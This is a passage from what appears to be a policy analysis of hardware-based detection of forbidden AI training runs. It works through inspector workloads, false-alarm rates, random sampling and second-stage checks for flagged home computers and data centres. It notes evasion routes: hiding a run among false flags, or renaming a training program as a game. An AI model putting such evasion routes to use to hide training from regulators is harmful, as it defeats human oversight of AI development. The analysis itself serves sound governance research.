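The usual reply is that a flag need only trigger a closer look, not an accusation, as with an anomaly under nuclear safeguards. The closer look can then rule out false alarms. Doctors handle the base-rate problem in a similar way, by following a cheap screening test with a more accurate one.

The first difficulty with home computers is the number of checks. At Shavit's pace of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, 3.06 million flags would occupy about 3,060 inspectors for a year, nearly 11 times as many as the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. If the regulator screened every computer monthly instead of yearly, it would need almost 37,000 inspectors.

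Each of those inspectors would find a breach about once every three years. Probably no one could stay attentive in such a job. Axelsson cites research on the control rooms of power stations, factories and large ships, which suggests that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. Here 99.97 per cent of the warnings would be false. Designers of burglar alarms have long known that false alarms help intruders, because guards who are used to them respond carelessly to a real one. Participants in a forbidden run could likewise hide among the false flags without evading the detector.

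The regulator could save a great deal of work by checking only a random sample of the flagged computers. With one true flag in about 3,100, some 7,100 checks would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one computer in breach. Seven inspectors could do that many, whereas the same chance without a detector would require about 230,000 checks. If the 1,000 computers in breach belonged to a single run, finding one might be enough to reveal that the run existed, though the inspectors would still have to find the other 999. If the breaches were unrelated, finding one would expose only that offender.

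An automatic second check could handle the full number. If it confirmed 90 per cent of the true flags, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 3,400 for half of the remaining flags to be true. That rate is much less strict than 1 in 100,000, but the second check has to achieve it on innocent computers that the first detector has already flagged. A game with power readings like those of training may also resemble training in other measurements. To establish the rate, the regulator would need about 10,000 innocent computers that the first detector had flagged. It would have to screen more than 300,000 to find them. The two-stage system would therefore need a trial about as large as one for a single very accurate detector.

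It is also unclear what the second check would be. The software could look up which program was running, which would immediately clear most gamers, but owners control their computers and can give a training program the name of a game. A timed challenge shows only that the GPU is busy. A copy of the weights in memory would be better evidence, but it requires protected firmware and someone to interpret the result. The most reliable method is for an inspector to examine the machine, but inspectors would then have to search the computers of more than three million innocent people a year.

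In the 10,000-GPU data centre example, the 1,264 flags would take one inspector about 15 months at Shavit's pace, or five inspectors three months. The inspectors would deal with a single operator, who could have agreed to the inspections in advance.
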